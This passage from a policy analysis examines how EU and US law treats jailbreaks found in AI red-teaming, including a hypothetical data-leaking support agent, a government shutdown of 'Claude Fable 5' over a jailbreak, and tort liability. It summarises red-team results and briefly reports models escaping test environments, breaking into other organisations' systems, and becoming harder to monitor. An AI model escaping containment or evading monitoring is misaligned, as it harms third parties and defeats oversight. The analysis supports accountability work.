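After release, Article 20 requires a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform deployers where applicable. Under that wording, a company can't avoid the duty by leaving a researcher's credible report unread. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Deployers that have reason to think normal use of the system creates such a danger must suspend its use and tell both the provider and the authorities.

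The act also addresses the problem of many hands. Article 17 requires a written accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for testing, risk management and incident reporting.

None of these articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Most of the high-risk duties had been due to start six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

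The delay may permanently exempt some systems. The original act largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption moves to the new dates, a developer with a weak system has a reason to launch it before December 2027.

### The most capable general models

A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 55 imposes extra duties on the developers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that arises from a model's advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss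 of control over the model among these risks.

These developers must evaluate their models, including by running and documenting adversarial testing, the act's term for red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. For models that were on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

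The word "mitigate" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it more specific. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that neither follows it nor meets an official European standard has to show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

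Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much of each systemic risk it will accept. It does this mainly by defining measurable tiers, such as levels of hacking capability. It then compares its test results with the tiers, and must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards turn out weaker than expected. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then reassess the risks.

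The code also requires safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and retraining. Developers must take into account how they release the model, so if its weights can be downloaded, the safeguards must withstand people who can retrain the model themselves. By the time of release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

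This is the closest any of the laws compared here comes to banning the release of a model with unacceptable risks. The developer still writes its own criteria, much as OpenAI decides for itself what will "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it now has to defend them to the AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can request documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. These powers make the office a forum in Bovens's full sense.

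The AI Office might use these powers in a case like GPT-5.6. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before OpenAI released the model. The AI Office could ask OpenAI why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, how quickly it expected to ban an attacker, and how much margin for error it had allowed. If the answers were poor, the office could test the model itself. The UK institute can't require any of this because it tests by agreement with the developer.

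However, a failed test doesn't by itself trigger an incident report. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for such a disruption to 15 days for serious damage to property. A jailbreak found in testing belongs in the report that accompanies the model's release, and the AI Office may receive that report only on release day.

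### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

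The first serious dispute concerns models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. They included the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and how they have since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

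On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, which doesn't describe a model escaping and breaking into a real company.

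The Commission might reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is weaker for a model its developer never meant to release, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident, than for one already on sale. If the companies win, a developer could know that its unreleased agents are easy to deceive and, under the act, still use them for its own research without having to explain itself to the AI Office.

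The exemption matters much less for a jailbreak of a released model. The developer may have found the weakness during exempt testing, but it still knows about the weakness at release, when the duty to mitigate clearly applies.

A bigger practical problem is that the AI Office depends on what developers report. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. That seems right, because a safety margin of any size is meaningless if the developer's red team was too small to find the jailbreak.

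### The Cyber Resilience Act and flaws nobody can remove

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include phones, routers and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and adopt a policy for coordinated disclosure.

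Part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These deadlines also cover older products. They apply only when there is reliable evidence of a real attack, so a red team's result doesn't trigger them.

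The act covers AI that is part of such a product. A programming agent that people install on their computers seems to qualify, as does a toy with a built-in chatbot. If the installed program can't work without a model running on the manufacturer's servers, the act generally treats that remote processing as part of the product. The EU regulates cloud services under other rules, so the act generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, even though it could cover the same model in an installed app.

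The act's definitions make it unlikely that the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities prevents the sale of every AI agent. A literal reading might have that effect, since everyone in the field knows that prompt injection sometimes works. But a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and the manufacturer applies the requirement on the basis of a risk assessment. A specific attack that testers have repeated on the finished product probably meets that test, while general knowledge that language models can be deceived hardly does. Sinha and colleagues draw much the same distinction.

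The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and its introductory recitals mention adversarial attacks as a vulnerability specific to AI. This weakens another argument manufacturers might make, that tricking a language model doesn't exploit a security vulnerability.

The duty concerns the whole product, so a manufacturer can comply by limiting what a deceived agent can do, even if the model can still be deceived. This is much harder when an agent needs dangerous permissions to do its job. The coding agents that Guan hijacked, for example, read text from strangers and had access to secret keys. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a warning like the one in Anthropic's documentation would probably not excuse the manufacturer of such a tool, and might help to prove that the manufacturer knew of the vulnerability. The requirement doesn't apply until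 December 2027, so no court has had to decide how much remaining risk it allows.

Manufacturers can't escape the ban by not looking for vulnerabilities, because the act also requires a risk assessment before sale and regular security tests afterwards. A manufacturer that had never tried to deceive its own agent would have trouble showing that it had done either properly.

### California and New York

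California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the law's important duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold based on computation misses any model that reaches the same abilities with less computing power.

Those large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. By the time they release a new model, developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of these risks and the role of outside evaluators.

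California's act requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards in its framework but sets no minimum for either. A company that promises to delay any model with an unrepaired universal jailbreak for biology could violate the act by releasing one, while a company that promises only to consider the jailbreak could release the same model with little risk of a violation. Because the act makes careful promises enforceable, it gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

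A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Not every well-known safety policy is a framework under the act. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirement in December 2025, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically violate California law.

The ban on false statements may be more useful when a test has failed. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If testers had just found a universal jailbreak for nerve agent requests, the developer would take a legal risk by announcing that its safeguards reliably block them. It could avoid that risk by making a more modest claim, and still release the model.

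Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As in Europe, a jailbreak found in a test does not normally count as such an incident.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's. It now mostly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Its reporting deadline of 72 hours is shorter than California's, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

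Neither state therefore forbids a developer to release a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk. Courts already apply a standard of reasonable care to doctors and car makers, which weakens the objection that "unreasonable" is too vague for such a ban and that a developer that knows its model can be jailbroken could never be sure it was safe from prosecution. The ban would have let the attorney general challenge a reckless release by a company that had followed a weak framework, which neither act clearly allows now.

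Even these modest acts face opposition in Washington. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the two acts stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Now that Democrats have won both chambers, Congress seems less likely to override the acts without replacing them with federal safety duties.

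### A customer-service agent that leaks data

Suppose a small software company builds a customer-service agent on a large developer's model and sells it to online shops in Europe and America. Before release, testers pretend to be a customer's husband, or a customer who has lost access to her email. In 5% of attempts, the agent reveals the customer's address and recent orders.

If one conversation in a thousand is dishonest, a shop with 100,000 conversations a month might receive 100 such attempts, and about five customers a month would have their details exposed. That is far from a catastrophe, but it could be serious for a customer hiding from a violent former partner.

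A fairly simple repair is to have the software around the agent require each customer to log in, and then let the agent read only that customer's records. A stranger couldn't persuade the agent to reveal someone else's records, because the agent wouldn't have access to them. Customers who have lost their passwords would need another way to get help, which is presumably why the company gave the agent wider access.

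| Law | What the 5% result requires before release | What a real leak requires afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary customer service | Nothing about the weakness | Nothing about the weakness |
| AI Act, if the agent also assesses customers' credit (from December 2027) | Reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, judge the rest acceptable and inform the shops | Correct or disable the agent at once if it breaks the rules, and inform the shops |
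| Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent is part of an installed product | From December 2027, no sale while the attack remains exploitable | An early warning within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting it; from December 2027, repair without delay |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Security appropriate to the risk | Normally, notice to the authority within 72 hours, and to customers if the risk to them is high |

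The AI Act has little effect on the customer service agent because customer service isn't among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The amendments of July 2026 also make clear that a system used only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Since August, the agent has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but this rule doesn't prevent it from giving someone's address to a stranger.

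The developer of the underlying model must also document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it, and the AI Office has opened a channel for those companies to report developers that don't. But the developer's duties on systemic risk would be unlikely to cover a leak of this size.

If a shop starts using the agent to decide who may buy on credit, however, the agent becomes high-risk, and the shop takes on the duties of a provider because it has changed the agent's purpose. Under the July amendments, the original provider must then inform the shop about "known limitations and failure modes", which would include the 5% result. The original provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Software companies will probably include this restriction in their standard terms.

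SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the software company, which is small and has trained no frontier model. They cover the model's developer if it is large enough, but even that developer wouldn't have to mention the leak, because it falls far short of a catastrophic risk. In the United States, the company faces more legal risk from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that fail to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data or that mislead people about its security.

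In Europe, the most useful law is the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and is left intact by the AI Act. The shop decides how its customers' data is used, so it must protect that data with measures appropriate to the risk. The software company has a similar duty if it processes the data for the shop, and so does the model's developer if the data passes through its servers. The regulation sets no maximum leak rate, but the shop would struggle to defend a rate of 5% to a data protection authority when restricting the agent's access would have prevented nearly all the leaks. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for inadequate security, and twice that for breaking the regulation's basic principles, including confidentiality.

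The GDPR can also require the shop to consult the data protection authority before launch. The shop must carry out an impact assessment if the agent's use of data is likely to create a high risk for customers, and it must consult the authority if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite its precautions. None of the newer laws requires a company to consult a regulator about a risk like this before releasing an AI system. But the GDPR duty depends on the shop knowing about the test. The software company has to help with the assessment if it processes the data, though a shop that never asks about red-teaming may never learn of the 5% result.

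If the testers had instead persuaded the model to help with a nerve agent in 5% of attempts, the rules for the largest models would apply rather than the GDPR. The European code would require a developer that had signed it to show why the risk was acceptable, while California would require the developer to summarise its risk assessment and follow its own framework. A jailbreak that got the model to write convincing scripts for defrauding pensioners would leak no personal data and would be unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage in one incident, so a developer could release the model without breaking any specific duty in these laws to fix the flaw.

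## When a government orders a model withdrawn: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a jailbreak, after the model had been available for three days. Neither California's act nor New York's lets an official do this. The department had previously used export controls on AI mainly to restrict chip sales. The model came back nineteen days later, and the government and the developer gave very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak had been.

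### What testers had found by launch day

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable's classifiers were an important safeguard because they passed suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was much worse at developing attacks in an Anthropic test. Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

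Several teams attacked the cyber safeguards before launch, though many of them tested a copy of Opus 4.8 with similar protections rather than Fable itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step work by an agent |
| Gray Swan's public bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
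| Gray Swan's private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on a second method | One Firefox attack and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Its system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and the tasks it gave testers included writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. This demanding definition explains the apparent conflict with the British result. The institute's technique drew out answers in more than one area of hacking, but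 it couldn't reliably get an agent to complete a long task from start to finish.

So the statement was accurate by Anthropic's definition. The British jailbreak might still have been broad enough for someone who only wanted answers to many forbidden questions. The institute didn't call it universal. It described its results as interim and was still modifying the attack when Fable went on sale.

Anthropic also wrote in the statement that nobody had disclosed even a narrow jailbreak of concern "that led to a harmful result". This is harder to defend, because the institute had reported that an agent sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic may have meant only reports since the launch, or only harm to real victims.

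### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the next two days, relying on unnamed sources on both sides. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

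Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos because of a national security threat, which the caller didn't describe. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

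Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

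CAISI, the government's testing centre, then examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from the test. If that summary is fair, it supports Anthropic's case more than the government's, because the old safeguards were in place when Commerce issued the order.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. He withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

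### The case for the order

The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. Amazon had good reason not to exaggerate, since it stood to lose money if Fable failed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. An official who ignored such a warning would have struggled to defend that decision if a power company had then been hacked.

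The model was also unusually capable. Only its safeguards kept Fable users from using Mythos's abilities, so a flaw in them could matter far more than the same flaw in a weaker model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because none had reached Mythos's level.

Finally, the government asked Anthropic to act before issuing the order. According to Sacks, officials wanted the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to repair the weakness or pause access. Another official, quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's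 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's conduct had destroyed trust.

There is a reasonable argument for caution. On that Friday the government couldn't be sure how much the technique could do, and nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital, whereas a pause can be lifted after a few days. The model was also only three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

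### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and its results unremarkable. In Amazon's report, Fable had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code to show how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the demonstration could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

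The company therefore classed the finding as a breach of Fable's safety margin. A source close to the company said it had also told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody had objected. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

These comparisons are strong evidence of what Amazon demonstrated, but weaker evidence of what the technique could do. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who reviewed the report, says the tests in it used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted on purpose. Weaker models could solve those problems, so the results couldn't show whether the technique would also unlock abilities that only Mythos has. Testing that required much harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the tests it describes all repeat Amazon's.

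### Moussouris's reading

Moussouris runs Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Before the order, Anthropic had shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

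She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that the researchers had needed several manual steps to get from its output to their final result. She would not call the behaviour a bypass. She also thought that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software, and that foreign models not covered by export controls would soon be about as capable.

Moussouris's prediction about the repair was half right. Anthropic did block the technique, at least in the form Amazon reported, but the repair caused false alarms on routine programming, much as she had expected. After Fable came back, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic has since moved partly towards her position. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, the new model allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had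 blocked on Fable 5.

Moussouris isn't a neutral judge, since Anthropic chose her and she campaigned against the order. But more than a hundred security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument. Most of them hadn't seen the report, so their agreement is better evidence about how defenders use AI than about this particular jailbreak.

### Was access to Fable an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce based the letter on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries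 such as China and Russia.

Lawyers disagree about how well either fits. A model's weights are fairly clearly technology, but Fable's users never receive them. They only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

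For foreign nationals inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "releases" technology to them by giving them access to Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reading stretches the term considerably. Commerce might reply that a rival can gradually extract the technology by training its own model on millions of Fable's answers. But the rules already exempt compiled programs in this situation, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code.

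Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That argument could support a control on dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all use of the model by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

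On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the matter. The withdrawal probably left the court little to decide.

### The order as a form of accountability

In a day of phone calls, Commerce went through something like Bovens's steps of questioning, judgement and consequences, and the consequences were severe. But no published standard specified how well Anthropic's safeguards had to resist attack, or how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would step in.

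The order also came without an explanation. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. This was a little overstated, since by then it had read a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. But it still had to guess what the charge was, and a company can't properly answer a charge without knowing what it is.

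In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak before the order, publishing even a summary of its findings would have answered much of the criticism. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to.

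The order was also poorly matched to the problem. Amazon had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the safeguards lifted. Read literally, it would have stopped a Canadian researcher at Anthropic from helping to repair Fable while letting an American criminal keep using it. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A better order might have limited programming work to verified customers until the repair was ready, without restricting anyone else.

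Anthropic had no obvious way to challenge any of this quickly. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had given the company a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access and by what criteria (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A company should be able to find most of these answers in a rulebook before it releases a model.

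The lack of published criteria also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Officials may well have acted in good faith, but they had given outsiders very little information to check this.

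On the evidence now public, the government had good grounds to demand an urgent answer from Anthropic and perhaps a short pause, but much weaker grounds for an order with no end date. Anthropic's refusal to pause for even a day or two also looks like a mistake, given who had raised the alarm and how much depended on the safeguards.

### Whether companies will keep looking

The case began when one company tested another's product and reported what it found, which is what regulators normally want. But the risk of a shutdown could discourage such reports. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if a model it relies on went offline for three weeks. If reporting a jailbreak has a 2% chance of causing such a shutdown, the report has an expected cost of $2 million, and the company's security team may decide to test something else. A competitor of the developer has the opposite incentive, to find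 a jailbreak and report it to the US government.

The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing results with CAISI if disclosure can trigger enforcement. It recommends thresholds for government review that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

Fear of an order can also encourage cooperation. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't come forward. Anthropic offered the government considerably more after the shutdown than before. The threat of an order probably works better on a large developer planning a launch, which Washington will hear about anyway, than on an outside researcher who can keep quiet.

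### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended. It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign engineers to help with the testing. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry, alongside the severity scale it was drafting.

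The second promise makes it more important to have a sensible procedure, because the next alarming report may come from Anthropic itself.

Lutnick's letter ending the controls also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private and that the terms therefore offer no guidance to the next company.

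### The June executive order

Ten days before it shut Fable down, the administration chose a voluntary approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president's order of 2 June, instructs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners jointly with officials.

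The order also says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the treatment of Fable a stark contradiction of that promise. It was a political contradiction, but whether it was a legal one is less clear, because the sentence limits only what that part of the order authorises, and Commerce relied on export law.

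Another part of the order set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and get patches distributed. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, as Moussouris noted. If a jailbroken model exposes a flaw in a widely used browser, the clearinghouse could be very useful for getting the browser repaired. But the order gives no agency the job of assessing a jailbreak in a model already on sale, which was the problem with Fable.

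The voluntary system soon became less voluntary in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It was unlikely to refuse so soon after the government had ordered Claude Fable 5 withdrawn. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step, and it released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration had approved.

On 4 August, officials went through a draft of the review framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The preview largely excluded developers of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so the largest companies know rules that some of their competitors don't know.

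### Proposals for a standing process

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also check reported jailbreaks and grade their severity as a permanent duty, keep the rest of the government informed, and decide what the public could safely be told. Depending on the severity, the response would range from a patch, to limiting access to verified users, to a full shutdown. CNAS suggests that in some cases the government might do better to strengthen the systems that attackers would target.

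This would have helped a good deal with Fable. The central dispute was whether weaker models could do the same things, and a competent team with the report could probably have checked that over a weekend. The team could also have tried variants on harder targets to test the part of Anthropic's case that Anthropic's own comparisons did not settle.

But CNAS proposes a way to find the facts and leaves the decision with the government, so an official could still order a shutdown after reading a reassuring assessment. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, Congress would require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before any emergency order against a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. Commerce could impose restrictions only if CAISI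 had made a written finding.

A 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened Fable's nineteen-day withdrawal, but the written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to answer on the first evening. According to DIGIT, the security professionals' open letter also included a condition that developers get time to fix the problem before enforcement. This may matter more in practice, though the period would have to be short, perhaps a day or two, when attackers might already have the technique.

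War on the Rocks published a proposal for a new agency, set up by statute, to review the security of AI models. The agency would take longer to create than an office within CAISI, but a later president couldn't abolish it unilaterally. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

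## Lawsuits over harm from a weakness the developer knew about

A government can act before anyone is hurt, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but lawsuits usually come later, when an injured person asks a court to make the developer pay. In the United States, these claims mostly fall under tort law, the law of wrongful injury, which judges have developed case by case and which varies by state. Tort law already applies to AI developers without a new statute. If a developer's own testers found the weakness, their report may be the most important evidence, because it shows what the company knew and when.

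### Negligence and the Hand test

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured them through that failure. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even people who have no contract with it. If a hacker jailbroke a chatbot and used it to shut down a hospital, a patient who had never used the chatbot might therefore have a claim against its developer.

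A developer can hardly argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable when its own testers demonstrated it in six hours. The test report also lets a jury examine what happened between the finding and the release, such as whether anyone tried to fix the weakness or suggested postponing the launch.

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

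B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that helps hackers attack hospitals. A two-week delay, costing $30 million, would allow a full repair. Without the repair, the jailbreak would have a 0.2% chance of leading to $20 billion in damage during the year the model is on sale. The expected loss is 0.002 × $20 billion, or $40 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so it would be careless to release the model without the repair. Before the test, the developer might reasonably have put the chance at 0.02%. The expected loss would then have been only $4 million, and releasing the model without the repair would not have been careless under the formula.

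Only the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves counts. If the repair stopped only half of the attacks, the delay would prevent $20 million in expected losses, which is less than the burden.

The developer might also argue that it could have released the model at once and repaired it two weeks later. If the risk is constant all year, delaying the launch avoids only two weeks of risk, worth about $1.5 million. This argument fails for a model with downloadable weights, and it is weaker if attackers rush to try new models. The plaintiff could also respond by proposing a cheaper precaution. If the developer could have switched off the model's help with hacking for those two weeks at a cost of $1 million, it was careless not to.

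Juries don't normally see this formula. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that California's standard instruction asks jurors how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The numbers mainly help show what the two sides disagree about.

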